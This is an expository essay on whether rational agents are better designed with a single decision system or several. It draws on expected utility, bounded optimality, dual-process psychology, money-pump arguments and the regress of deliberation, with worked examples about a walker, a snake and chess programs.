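# Whether rational agents are better designed as one decision system or several

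## What does it mean for an agent to have one decision system or several?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a rat, a chess program or a robot. An agent with one decision system uses a single procedure to turn information into action for every choice it faces. An agent with several systems has different procedures, such as a fast habitual one and a slow reflective one, and some way of settling which of them controls what it does next.

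Whether a rational agent is better off with one decision system or several is a question about design. Some philosophers argue on theoretical grounds that a single conscious, rational procedure would be simpler, so a mind with two procedures needs explaining. Psychologists have debated for decades whether human thinking comes in two types, and robot builders have had to choose an arrangement. The idea that a mind has parts is much older. The book chapter *Conscious and unconscious action* traces it as far back as early Hindu texts and to Plato, who divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, each with its own goals and abilities.

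Part of the disagreement comes from the word "system", which can mean a region of the brain, a style of thinking, a set of desires or a block of code. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, Keren and Schul reviewed two-system theories in psychology and questioned both their coherence and the evidence for them. Here, a *decision system* means a part of an agent that can turn information into a choice of action by its own method. An agent has a *unified architecture* if one decision system makes every choice, even if many other parts, such as eyes, memory and a map, feed it information.

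### A walker and a stick

A walker on a woodland path sees a thin curved shape ahead and jumps back. Then she looks properly, sees that it is a stick, thinks for a moment and walks on.

The neuroscientist LeDoux (2002), in *Emotion, Memory and the Brain*, used nearly this case to explain how the brain produces fear. Signals from the eyes reach the thalamus, a relay station, then take two routes to the amygdala, which sets off defensive reactions. The direct route has only one neural link, so it is fast, but it carries a crude picture. The other route runs through the cortex and has several links. It carries a much more detailed picture, and its later signal either confirms that there is a snake or stops the reaction. LeDoux generalised this from work on sounds, mostly in rats, so the snake example illustrates the theory but does not test it.

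"Several systems" can mean three things. An agent can have several *procedures*, meaning more than one way of computing a choice in pursuit of the same goal. It can have several *goals*, meaning that its parts would rank the same outcomes differently even if they shared all their information. A *subagent* is a part that we can describe as having its own goals. And an agent can have several *triggers*, meaning that more than one part can start an action without waiting for the rest.

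If LeDoux is right, the walker has several triggers, because her jump begins before she has recognised the shape and her later thinking starts her walking again. She probably has several procedures too, since matching a curved outline to a danger cue is a different computation from looking closely, remembering last night's storm and concluding that the path is safe. Her behaviour gives no sign of several goals, since both the jump and the walk suit someone who wants to get home without being bitten.

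A different walker, who knows that the thing is a stick and is in no hurry but still cannot make herself step over it, might show a conflict of goals, though even that description is open to dispute. LeDoux reports that stress can bring back a phobia after successful treatment, which suggests that the old fear memory had stayed dormant. One could describe that memory as a subagent that wants to avoid snakes above all else, or as a trigger that new information does not affect.

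### Expected utility, and the cost of working it out

Decision theory has a standard answer to what the walker should do. For each act open to her, take every state the world might be in, multiply its probability by the value of what the act would bring about in that state, and add up:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here *a* is an act, *s* is a possible state of the world, *p(s)* is the probability the agent gives that state, and *u(a,s)* is the utility of the outcome, a number for how much the agent values it. *EU(a)* is the act's expected utility, and a rational agent in this sense chooses the act with the highest *EU*.

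Suppose that being bitten has a utility of −1,000 for the walker, that jumping back has a utility of −1 and always prevents the bite, and that walking past a stick has a utility of 0. At first glance she gives "snake" a probability of 2 per cent. Walking on then has an expected utility of 0.02 × (−1,000) + 0.98 × 0 = −20, and jumping has −1, so she should jump. After a proper look she lowers the probability to one in 10,000. Walking on now has an expected utility of −0.1, and jumping still has −1, so she should walk on. She should jump only if the probability of a snake is above one in 1,000. The example puts numbers on LeDoux's point that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

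A single procedure that applies one formula to one set of utilities would produce first the jump and then the walk, if it ran fast enough. A change of mind therefore doesn't prove that an agent has two decision systems.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), built a definition of rationality around that proviso. They call an agent perfectly rational if it maximises expected utility at every instant, given what it has perceived, and they point out that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because computing the best action takes time. A chess program that searches until it finds the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

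Their remedy starts by separating three things that earlier definitions had blurred. The *agent function* is the bare mapping from everything the agent has perceived so far to what it does next. The *program* is the code that produces this behaviour. The *architecture* is the machine that runs the code, with its limited speed and memory. (This is a narrower use of the word than in "unified architecture".) One can write down many agent functions that no program could deliver on time on a given machine. So Russell and Subramanian maximise over programs:

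$$l_{opt} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

*M* is the machine, and the set 𝓛 with subscript *M* contains every program that can run on it. **E** is the range of environments the agent may meet, weighted by their probabilities, and *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on that machine in those environments. An agent with the program *l*ₒₚₜ is *bounded-optimal*, meaning that it does as well as any program could on the same hardware, including the effects of time spent computing while the world changes. The later survey *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) describes the change as optimising "over programs rather than actions".

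For the walker, the question becomes which program, in a brain like hers, would do best over a lifetime of paths, sticks and snakes, rather than which act is best at the instant the shape appears. The definition does not specify how many decision systems such a program contains.

### How to count

Two programs can implement the same agent function, one with a single procedure and the other with five, and an observer who sees only their behaviour cannot tell which is which. The number of decision systems in an agent depends on its internal structure and on how finely one describes that structure.

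An agent can have many parts but only one decision system. A chess program has subroutines that list legal moves, score positions and track time, but none of them chooses a move on its own. Similarly, millions of neurons may together carry out one procedure. A single system can also work in more than one way, as the digestive system does when it breaks down milk sugar with one enzyme and table sugar with another.

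Mental arithmetic shows that the number of systems we find depends on the level of description. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used 2 + 2 as an example of fast, automatic thinking and 17 × 24 as an example of slow thinking. But people do the longer sum in steps, such as 10 × 24, and many of these steps are close to automatic. Working memory, a small short-term store, holds the results in between. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* concludes that slow thinking consists largely of fast components in a chain. It quotes the psychologist Jonathan Evans, who compares the mechanisms behind slow thinking to "ad hoc committees" that form for one problem and then disband. We therefore find many small processes if we count steps, but two kinds of thinking, or perhaps one kind with and without working memory, if we count whole tasks.

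No level is the true one, but four questions make the count usable. Given two candidates for the title of decision system:

- Do they work from different inputs?
- Do they reach a choice by different methods?
- Could each govern behaviour with the other out of action?
- Can they favour different acts at the same moment?

The questions about method and about acting alone matter most. Different inputs are only a hint of separate systems, because two procedures can process the same picture in different ways. Disagreement counts only if it occurs at the same moment, because any procedure can contradict its own earlier output once it has learned more. Speed is not on the list. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* proposes that when people answer differently after a delay, the later answer may come from the same mechanism running for longer rather than from a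 second system.

By the definition given above, the rats in LeDoux's experiments are better described as having one decision system for defensive reactions, with a rough input and a detailed one. His laboratory taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a mild shock to the feet. Rats without an auditory cortex still learned to fear a single tone, and so did rats without the direct connections from thalamus to amygdala, which relied on the longer route through the cortex. Each route can therefore work alone, which seems to satisfy the third question of the test, but both end in the same part of the amygdala, and a common output stage starts the freezing and the rise in blood pressure.

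So if the walker has a second decision system, it is whatever considers the stick and sets her walking, not the slow route to the amygdala. That candidate does well on the test. It draws on memory and a close look, while the jump needs only an outline, and it appears to use a different method. It can choose a way home when nothing has startled her, and the jump can happen without it. The two can also disagree, as when someone's legs tense at something they have already identified as a stick.

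### Arbitration

An agent with two decision systems needs a process that settles which of them controls the action, or how their outputs combine. This process is called *arbitration*, and it can be very simple. In the agents that Russell and Subramanian analyse, each decision procedure is a black box described by its running time and its quality, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. The machine runs the procedures one after another on the same input, and at the deadline it carries out the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure that has finished. Such an agent has several procedures but only one goal, since a single utility function measures every quality, and only one component that executes actions, since the procedures only recommend them.

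Arbitration can also be a race between processes. Devaine, Waszak and Mamassian (2013), in *Dual Process for Intentional and Reactive Decisions*, asked people to anticipate their response to a stimulus, which appeared after a varying delay. People could still adjust their first decision if the stimulus came early enough. The researchers fitted this behaviour with a model in which an intentional process and a stimulus-driven one race separately towards a threshold and influence each other only after that stage.

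The agent can also learn which system to rely on. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, proposed studying the human mind as a rational user of limited computing resources. An earlier model of theirs, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) summarises, applies this idea to the choice among strategies. The agent learns from experience to predict which way of thinking suits which type of problem.

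An agent can try to maximise *U(π) − C(π)*, where *U(π)* is the utility of a policy *π* and *C(π)* is a penalty for the computing needed to evaluate it, but finding the maximum also takes computing. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) raises this objection to reasoning about reasoning in general. A crude rule such as "take the best answer that is ready" largely avoids the problem because it requires almost no reasoning.

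Whether an agent with an arbiter has one decision system or several depends on how the arbiter works. If it weighs the recommended acts on their merits, then it makes the choice, the other parts only supply recommendations, and the agent has one decision system. If it only applies a rule about the procedures themselves, such as selecting whichever reaches a threshold first, then it never evaluates an act. The selected procedure makes the choice, and the agent has several decision systems.

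### Model-free and model-based choice

Learning researchers distinguish two methods of choosing. *Model-free* choice picks the act with the highest stored value, based on a running record of the rewards that followed each act in the past. This takes very little computation at the moment of choice, but the stored values adjust slowly when the world changes. *Model-based* choice uses a model of the world to predict what each act would lead to, and picks the act with the best predicted consequences. This takes more computation, but a single new fact, such as that a bridge is closed, can change the choice at once.

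*Don't Let Me Do That!*, an article on why agents restrict their own future choices, distinguishes three controllers of behaviour. A habitual controller gradually learns fixed responses to situations, a deliberative one searches through a representation of what causes what, and a Pavlovian one releases approach or avoidance reactions typical of the species. The walker's jump fits the Pavlovian controller best, because she need never have met a snake before. Its speed alone does not make it "model-free". *Multiple Systems in Decision Making*, a review article, also describes the usual split between one automatic and one controlled system as too simple and too vague.

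### Conscious, deliberate, rational

The phrase "a conscious, rational procedure" combines properties that can occur separately. A process is *conscious* if the agent is aware of it. It is *deliberate*, as used here, if it works through options and their consequences step by step. It is *rational* if it leads to actions that serve the agent's goals well, whether the standard is expected utility or bounded optimality.

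On the numbers above, the walker's jump is rational even though she doesn't deliberate. LeDoux argues that learned fear of this kind doesn't depend on awareness, since fruit flies and snails acquire it too. The fright that comes with the jump is conscious, but the walker didn't reason her way to it. A chess program deliberates in the plainest sense, by going through moves and replies, and its programmer can leave open whether it is aware of anything. A walker who stands over a real viper, consciously checking its markings against a list, is deliberating but not being rational.

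Evans makes the related point that, in experiments, a correct answer does not reveal what kind of thinking produced it. People can carefully apply the wrong rule, and an expert's intuition is often right. The word "deliberate" is also ambiguous, because it can mean "on purpose" as well as "carefully thought through". The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh give the example of a skilled typist, who never starts typing without intending to but does not monitor her fingers. She types on purpose, but mostly unconsciously and without deliberating about keys. Someone who shows that an agent should have a single rational procedure must therefore still show that the procedure should be conscious or deliberate.

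## Why would one conscious, rational procedure be the simpler design?

Suppose a designer is building an agent from scratch and can give it a procedure that always chooses rationally. It is hard to see what she would gain by adding a second one. The second procedure would change what the agent did only when the two disagreed, and following it then would make things worse. On this view, an agent like the walker, who jumps by one process and walks on by another, has a more complicated mind than she needs, and the extra complexity has to be explained.

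### The argument in steps

Various writers have put forward parts of this argument. The full version below is a reconstruction.

1. A designer can build a procedure, P, that picks the best available act in every situation the agent will face.
2. If she adds another procedure, Q, then in each situation Q picks either the same act as P or a different one.
3. When Q picks the same act, it is redundant.
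4. When Q picks a different act, that act is at best equally good and usually worse.
5. An agent with both procedures also needs arbitration, which takes extra parts and can go wrong.
6. So an agent with P alone does at least as well as an agent with both, and is simpler.
7. P is conscious deliberation.
8. So the simplest good design is a single conscious, rational procedure, and a mind with anything more needs explaining.

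The reasoning up to step 6 is valid, and a line of algebra shows why. Let *V(a,s)* be the value of doing act *a* in situation *s*, and let *P(s)* be the act that P picks there. Since P always picks the best act available, no arbiter can improve on it, even by blending the two recommendations into some third act. If arbitration costs an amount *c*, then on average

$$V_{both} \le V_{P} - c$$

This holds however good Q is, but it depends heavily on the word "every" in the opening premise. Suppose P is right in 90 situations out of 100 and Q in 70, but Q is right in six of the ten that P gets wrong. An arbiter that could recognise those six would raise the agent's score to 96, while one that tossed a coin each time would lower it to 80 on average. So once P makes mistakes, a worse procedure can still be worth having if the arbitration is good enough.

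Step 3's use of "redundant" also assumes that P never breaks down. Engineers often install a redundant part as a backup. If P and Q each break down on one occasion in 100, independently of each other, both will be out of action on only one occasion in 10,000.

Consciousness plays no part in steps 1 to 6, so step 7 needs a defence of its own.

### Who has made the argument

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, begin with a biological version of the puzzle. People have attributed many kinds of behaviour to conflict within the animal or human mind, but such conflict seems harmful compared with seamless decision-making, and how it fits with evolution is unclear. They answer with a mathematical analysis in which physiological limits can make a conflicted system the best one.

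The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* comes closest to making the whole argument. Natural selection favours genes only for the copies they leave, but people want sugar, sex, status and friendship for their own sake, and they have invented contraception. The essay suggests that a human engineer would have built a neater agent, with reproduction as its only goal and one general reasoner to pursue it. This agent would eat because it knew it needed food to reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as they did more harm than good.

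According to the essay, knowledge can in principle replace any drive. An agent without a separate drive to eat will still eat if it knows that it would otherwise starve. Likewise, if exploring for no particular reason tends to be useful, an agent that knows this will explore without a separate drive for curiosity.

That is an argument for merging goals, but one can extend it to procedures. A reasoner that knew it was worth jumping back from thin curved shapes would do so without needing a separate reflex, provided it reached that conclusion before the snake struck.

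Readers on an internet forum raised similar objections to Alexander's (2010) *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, which divided the mind into an unconscious part and a conscious one, and linked the conscious part to the need to make a good impression on other people. One reader compared the model to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to rescue their theory of planetary motion, and thought it would be much easier to evolve better ways of hiding lies than to evolve consciousness. Another complained that the model lacked a plausible evolutionary history, without which a theorist can give the two parts whatever motives fit the data. A third reported having one undivided mind and being aware of only some of its activity, and saw being torn over what to do as only a sign of conflict.

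These are intuitions rather than evidence, and how undivided a mind feels is a poor guide to how many unconscious processes it contains. But one reply in the same discussion identifies a gap in the design argument. Suppose other people expect everyone to have a conscious part that is more trustworthy than the rest. Someone who lacked that part but had a somewhat more trustworthy unconscious would look worse than he was, because observers would assume a conscious part had already improved his behaviour. An agent's success would then depend partly on what others believe about its internal structure. The inequality above leaves this out, because in it an agent's value depends only on the acts it chooses.

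### One body, one decision

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues for unity on the grounds that a person has only one body to act with. Her paper *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) replies to Derek Parfit, who had argued that personal identity is not a deep fact. She imagines that the two halves of someone's brain disagree about what to do and that each sends its own orders to the limbs. The two sides of the body then try to do different things, and neither half of the brain achieves anything. The halves therefore have to come to a single decision.

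Arbitration is enough to meet this need. Korsgaard herself compares a person to a state, which exists once citizens have adopted a way of resolving conflicts and making decisions together. The citizens don't have to merge. She also discusses people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected but who still behave normally in everyday life. The hemispheres seem to communicate in other ways. For example, when the left one turns the neck to look at something, the right one detects the tug and looks too. Two decision systems could share a body with little more central control than that. Some acts also don't compete for the same limbs, so the walker can keep her footing by habit while she plans her dinner.

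Another of Korsgaard's arguments comes closer to supporting a unified architecture. When a person deliberates, it seems to her that she is something over and above her desires and that she chooses among them for reasons, rather than waiting to see which one wins. An arbiter that weighed the possible acts in this way would be the agent's one decision system, by the criterion for arbitration given earlier. But Korsgaard allows that the strongest desire may in fact win. Her point is about how an agent has to regard itself while it deliberates, and an agent could regard itself as a single chooser whatever mechanisms produced its behaviour.

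### The money pump

She also applies the argument to long-term plans. A career or a friendship takes years, so a person who wants one needs her future self to cooperate. An agent whose decision systems keep undoing each other's work can't carry out such plans, and other people may be able to profit from the conflict.

Decision theorists illustrate this with a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose the walker has £10 and permit A, which lets her use the woodland path. Permit B is for the road around the wood. Her old fear of snakes makes her prefer B to A, whatever she learns about the path. This fear controls her choices at the edge of the wood, where she will pay £1 to swap A for B. Her deliberate system controls her choices at home. There she prefers A because the path is shorter, and she will pay £1 to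 swap back.

A trader who meets her at the wood each morning and calls at her house each evening makes £2 a day from her. After five days she has the permit she started with and no money. Both her systems assign value to money, so both would rank her original position above this one.

We can state exactly when the trick works. For each system *i*, let *dᵢ* be the value it puts on B minus the value it puts on A, in pounds. If the trader charges a fee *f* for each swap, he needs

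$$d_1 > f \quad \text{and} \quad d_2 < -f$$

The trader can therefore keep collecting fees only if one system prefers B and the other prefers A, each by more than the fee. If both prefer B, the walker pays for B once and never pays to go back. This condition does not depend on either system's speed, method or awareness. The trader cannot repeatedly charge a walker whose habit and plan rank the two permits alike, even if they reach that ranking differently.

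Two systems with the same goal can still rank the permits differently if one has old information. For example, the fast system may have learned about vipers that have since disappeared from the wood. The trader can exploit this difference too, but only until both systems have the new information. Better communication is therefore the remedy, but it would not resolve a disagreement about goals.

Rival goals do not make a money pump inevitable either, because the trader also needs the two systems to settle their conflicts in a way that can be exploited. If the deliberate system always had the final say over purchases, the walker would keep permit A and her £10. If a swap needed the consent of both systems, she would keep whichever permit she already had.

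But finding a good rule for rival goals can be hard. As *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* points out, many ways of combining the preferences of several agents produce no consistent ranking. Majority voting is one example. Suppose that three subagents rank three permits as follows:

| Subagent | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | A | B | C |
| Comfort | B | C | A |
| Ambition | C | A | B |

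Each ranking makes sense on its own, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the majority decides, an agent that holds A will pay £1 to swap it for C, another £1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, which leaves it with A again and £3 poorer.

A single decision system can have the same fault. If one procedure prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can lead it through the same three swaps. So the money pump is an argument for consistent rankings. It counts against having several decision systems only when they keep disagreeing about what is worth having and have no good way to settle their disagreements.

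### Is a mind without conflict better?

The walker lost her money because she acted on each preference in turn. The trader can't exploit a person who feels two opposing desires but chooses between them and sticks to the choice. Some philosophers nevertheless treat the absence of inner conflict as an ideal. In *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, Brunning (2015) describes a strong version in Plato, for whom reason knows what is valuable and brings desires and feelings into harmony with it, and then argues against several modern versions.

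The philosopher Michael Smith thinks that our desires ought to fit together, much as our beliefs should. Brunning replies that coherence for its own sake isn't a rational aim even for beliefs. Beliefs at least aim at truth, but it is not clear what desires aim at. The aim might be getting what one wants, but desires that fit together are not always easier to satisfy. Some unified sets of desires are also harmful, as cases of neurosis show.

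Harry Frankfurt argues that ambivalence about what to do is irrational, undermines action and amounts to self-betrayal. Brunning, following a suggestion by David Velleman, replies that the damage usually comes from how people respond to their ambivalence. For example, panicking about mixed feelings toward a job may harm someone more than the feelings themselves would. Brunning accepts that one kind, "obstructive ambivalence", is harmful in itself. It reflects a deeper distortion in a person's ability to be moved by her desires and so to make decisions, and reasoning does not readily remove it.

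Brunning also argues that conflict is sometimes the morally better state, because both feelings fit the situation. For example, a person who wins a promotion over a close friend might be right to be both glad and sorry. Someone who felt only one would be less conflicted but would miss part of the situation.

How much this matters to a designer depends on what she is trying to simplify. Brunning gives good reasons to doubt that an agent should have only one set of feelings and desires, at least if it lives a human life with human attachments. But one decision system could take both the gladness and the sorrow into account, so this doesn't settle how many procedures the agent should have. A designer who could choose an agent's goals from scratch might also avoid some conflicts that people can't.

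### What "simpler" can mean

A design can be simple because it has a short description, has few parts and connections, or needs little computation for each choice. Designs often have one of these properties without the others. For example, a chess program that searches every possible continuation to the end of the game has a short description, but it needs an impractical amount of computation to choose most moves.

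A program that plays perfect chess is easy to write. Let *v(p)* be the value of a position *p* for the player whose turn it is, with 1 for a won game, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the game is not over, then

$$v(p) = \max_m \left[-v(p_m)\right]$$

where *m* is a legal move and *p* with subscript *m* is the position after it. The minus sign is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player. The program applies this rule to every possible continuation until each game ends, and then plays the move with the highest value. Apart from the rules of chess, it takes only a few lines.

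The program would take too long for anyone to run. If a typical position has about 30 legal moves and a game lasts 80 moves, counting both players, the program has to examine about 30⁸⁰ lines of play, or roughly 10¹¹⁸. A machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 10¹⁰⁰ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

At the other extreme, a program could store the right move for every position and look it up. It would do almost no computing during a game, but no computer could store that many moves. A practical program might combine a list of good opening moves with a limited search for later in the game. It would then have two decision systems and a rule for switching from the list to the search.

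| Design | Length of description | Decision systems | Computation per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | A few lines and the rules | One | Impossibly large |
| Table of every position | Impossibly long | One | One lookup |
| Stored openings and limited search | Moderate | Two, with a rule for switching | One lookup, or a search cut short |

These two single-system chess designs are impossible to use, but a limited search without stored openings would also be a single system, and it would work. So chess doesn't show that two systems are better, but it does show that a short description of a design can be useless to someone who has to build it.

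A design with one rational procedure takes longer to describe outside a game. The rules of chess fit on a page, but an agent in a wood needs to know about snakes, sticks, weather and its own legs. When the engineer in *Thou Art Godshatter* replaces drives with knowledge, the reasoning procedure stays short, but much of the complexity moves from the drives into a longer list of facts.

The design argument is strongest when we count parts and connections. An agent with one decision system needs one connection from its senses to the system and another from the system to its muscles. An agent with two systems and an arbiter needs five connections: two from the senses to the systems, two from the systems to the arbiter, and one from the arbiter to the muscles. With *n* systems it needs 2*n* + 1, and more if the systems also communicate directly. Something can go wrong at each connection. For example,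 the walker's two systems each had a sensible ranking, but she lost her money because of how control passed between them.

Whether a single system is simpler overall depends on how much it has to contain. A boiler can have a thermostat and a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, and the two don't need to be connected. An engineer could replace both with one controller that measured temperature and pressure and worked out what to do, but the controller might well have more parts than the thermostat and the valve together.

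Scientists also use "simple" to describe theories. In *The Unity of Higher Cognition*, Sorensen argues that experimental findings cast doubt on the division of human thought into two types, and that simpler models without such types might be preferable. That is a reason not to assume two systems in people until the evidence requires it, but it doesn't show that one system would be easier to build. For example, exhaustive search would be a very simple theory of how a chess player chooses moves, but no chess player works that way.

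### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes that computation uses no time or other resources. Once time matters, as it does for bounded optimality, a second procedure that reaches the same answer sooner is no longer redundant, and a slightly worse answer in time can be better than a perfect one that comes late. *Multiple Systems in Decision Making* reports that explicit computational models have identified basic trade-offs that a single system imposes. But choosing between systems also takes time and effort. *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* (2021) weighs this against the flexibility of having several, and asks why a mind should have two systems "rather than, say, one or 93".

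The argument also assumes that the designer starts from nothing. *Thou Art Godshatter* explains the human mix of desires mainly by the fact that evolution did not. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. When reasoning appeared, animals first used it to get the rewards that already existed, such as food and sex. Adding reasoning to the existing brain was a far smaller change than rebuilding the whole brain around a single goal. The simplest next step can therefore be quite different from a step toward the simplest finished design, and a process that can only take small steps may never reach that design.

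Finally, a single procedure has to do everything that rational choice involves, and if it is conscious, it has to do so within the limits of conscious thought. Rational choice may include deciding what to aim for. In the draft paper *Serial Hyperspecializers, and How They Think*, the philosopher Elijah Millgram (2006) takes up this problem by treating human agency as the answer to a design problem. He asks what the human way of choosing is good for, not how it came about. He points out that eyes solve the problem of seeing, whatever their history.

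Millgram imagines a species named after the Piltdown Man hoax. Each member identifies its surroundings at birth, loads a suitable set of goals and habits, and follows them until it dies. One born by the sea becomes a fisherman, and one born in the mountains herds yaks. A single consistent set of standards would suit such a creature well. But it can't adapt if its surroundings change, so the fisherman can't become a merchant if the fish disappear.

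People can move into new kinds of life, and Millgram thinks this changes what a good design looks like. Someone who does so can't judge her new life entirely by the standards of the old one, and she hasn't yet developed the standards of the new one. She needs signals that don't depend on her current goals. Pleasure indicates that things are improving, while frustration and boredom indicate that it may be time to leave. She may also pursue several activities at once whose standards have no common measure. Millgram's example is a woman who divides her time between medical journalism, avant-garde art and a country home, and who can't use the standards of any of these to work out how many hours in the garden an exhibition is worth.

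He concludes that we should expect people to be partly disunited, with their behaviour well ordered within each activity but much less so between activities. He criticises Korsgaard and other philosophers for treating unity as the ideal. His evidence is mostly everyday observation, and he concedes that a useful design isn't necessarily a rational one. He notes an important exception in raising children, which is often tedious and frustrating, so parents have to override the signals to stop.

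Someone who favours a unified architecture could accept much of this and treat boredom and frustration as information that one decision system weighs against everything else the agent cares about. The problem Millgram raises is that the system would weigh them by its current standards, which may be what the agent needs to give up. On his account, boredom sometimes has to move people to act against plans they still endorse, and they may be unable to say afterwards why they did it.

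## Could conscious deliberation make every decision?

According to the design argument, the one rational procedure should be conscious deliberation. That step fails if some of an agent's choices can't be conscious, can't be deliberate, or turn out better when made another way.

Alexander defends something close to letting conscious deliberation make every decision in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, an essay about akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement). He compares two accounts of a drinker who claims he wants to stop. In the first, the man really wants to stop, but an unconscious force takes over his actions. In the second, he really wants to drink, and his conscious mind believes whatever makes him look good. Alexander points out that both accounts describe the same mechanism, in which the conscious mind determines what the man says and the unconscious mind determines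 what he does. They differ only over which preference to call real. He sides with the conscious one because he thinks conscious minds can be rational, consider morality and have experiences, and unconscious minds can't.

One reader asked why an unconscious mind couldn't have all three properties. Alexander's reply depends partly on his definitions. He defines his "conscious self" as the part that produces his inner speech and determines what he believes he would do with unlimited willpower, and his "unconscious self" as whatever stops him from doing it. In one of his examples, he reasons that there are no ghosts, but something still makes him sleep with the light on.

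The objector answered that such cases show only that unconscious processes make mistakes. Conscious reasoning makes mistakes too, so ranking them would require evidence about both. And if "unconscious" means whatever defeats a person's considered plans, as Alexander defines it, the unconscious will look irrational however well other unconscious processes work, because the definition excludes their successes.

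Unconscious processing has many successes. Alexander himself mentions chess players, who must unconsciously rule out most of several dozen possible moves before consciously comparing the best few. He grants that such processing is complex but compares it to the abilities of honeybees, and much of the discussion then turns to whether the unconscious deserves moral consideration.

A designer can leave that question open, because the chess player's filter can serve the player's goals without awareness. If the filter discards the best move, the player may never consciously consider that move. But the filter doesn't make the final choice, so the player may still have a single decision system with unconscious parts that supply candidate moves.

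### The regress of deliberation

Even a mind that did all its reasoning consciously would have to stop reasoning at some point. Suppose a walker reaches a fork at dusk and weighs the two paths. She must also choose how long to weigh them, since a hasty decision may lead her into a bog and a slow one will leave her in the dark. If she has to deliberate about every choice, she has to deliberate about how long to weigh the paths, then about how long to spend on that question, and so on.

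Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes the levels at which someone could decide how much to save for retirement. At the first level, the options are sums of money. At the second, they include methods for choosing a sum. The third adds ways of choosing among those methods, and the reasoning has no natural stopping point.

Every brain or computer has a shortest step it can perform. If that step takes *δ* seconds, the walker needs at least *nδ* seconds for *n* levels of deliberation, so infinitely many levels would take forever. Without a shortest step, they could take a finite time. If she spent a minute on the paths and half as long on each level as on the one below it, the total would be two minutes. Either way, she has nowhere to begin, because each deliberation has to wait for the one above it.

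Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, showed that economists can consistently describe an agent who must also decide how to decide. In a version of his example, someone can take $100 for certain or a gamble that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She has all the information she needs, but she doesn't know what it implies until she does the computation. Her options therefore also include trying to compute the answer and looking for a book of faster methods. She may be unsure about these options too, and the ways of resolving that uncertainty are further options.

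Let *𝒟(O)* be the set of options that results when we start with the set *O* and add every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about it. Lipman proves that some set *O** satisfies

$$O^* = \mathcal{D}(O^*)$$

so at that point there is nothing left to add. Constructing this set may take more steps than there are whole numbers, but the theorist carries out the construction. The agent just takes whichever option looks best to her, which may be an act or a further computation. No deliberation precedes that last choice. Lipman's result therefore rescues the economist's model, but it doesn't rescue the idea that an agent could deliberate about everything.

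Thorstad doubts that the limit of such a sequence describes a problem real people face, since each level is much harder to solve than the last and soon adds little. The philosopher Jon Elster proposes that the agent stop at some level and accept an option that is good enough. Thorstad objects that the agent must still set a standard for "good enough", and it can deliberate about that standard too.

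His own solution is to judge each level separately. The walker can choose the right path, or the right amount of thought about paths, without solving every level at once. People probably face only the first few levels, and the rational response to a twelfth-order question may be to do nothing about it. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) recommends accepting a less than optimal choice at the highest level because "at some level, one has to take one's chances". It also describes a similar regress about relevance, in which an agent that tried to consider only relevant facts might first have to examine the irrelevant ones to exclude them.

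A further question is what makes it rational to stop deliberating, which Lin treats as the heart of the regress problem. Bounded optimality suggests an answer. Russell and Subramanian argue that an agent could hardly justify imperfect deliberation if it considered only the decision in front of it. The justification has to come from the whole program. A designer, evolution, or the agent's own past learning can install a stopping rule that works well on average, and the agent then follows the rule without re-deriving it.

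### A stopping rule in numbers

*Learning to select computations* (2017) contains a small formal model of such a rule. An agent has to predict which of two outcomes will occur. Each round of thinking carries a penalty and gives the agent one piece of uncertain evidence. Stopping is one of the available actions, and the agent can think for at most 29 rounds before it has to answer.

Suppose it begins with no idea how likely either outcome is. If *a* pieces of evidence favour one outcome and *b* favour the other, its chance of a correct prediction is

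$$\frac{\max(a,b)+1}{a+b+2}$$

After one thought, this chance is 2/3. A second thought will agree with the first with probability 2/3, which raises the chance to 3/4, or disagree with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is still 2/3, so an agent that looks only one thought ahead should stop.

That would often be a mistake. If the second thought disagrees, a third will break the tie and raise the chance from 1/2 to 3/5. Under this plan the average chance becomes 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 3/5 = 0.7. The agent gains about 3.3 percentage points for an average of one and a third extra thoughts, so carrying on is worthwhile if each thought costs less than 2.5 per cent of the prize. A better stopping rule looks further ahead, but looking ahead takes computation. This brings back the regress on a smaller scale, so at some point the agent has to follow a rule without checking how good it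 is.

### Subroutine or second system?

The regress proves that an agent that deliberates must contain some process that operates without prior deliberation, but not that this process is a decision system. It could be a stopping rule, which is a subroutine like the clock in a chess program. A stopping rule ends a walker's deliberation about which path to take, but it doesn't choose the path. It couldn't guide her actions if she were unable to deliberate, and it never selects a different path from the one she is considering.

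This verdict depends on what happens when deliberation stops. If the walker's deliberation always keeps a current best guess, as some search programs do, she acts on that guess, and one decision system is enough. But if darkness falls before she has formed any view and she takes the left path because she always does, she has chosen by habit. Habit can also settle her choice on other evenings, and its method differs from deliberation's, so by the earlier test it is a second decision system. A designer can avoid needing this second system by ensuring that deliberation always has an answer ready.

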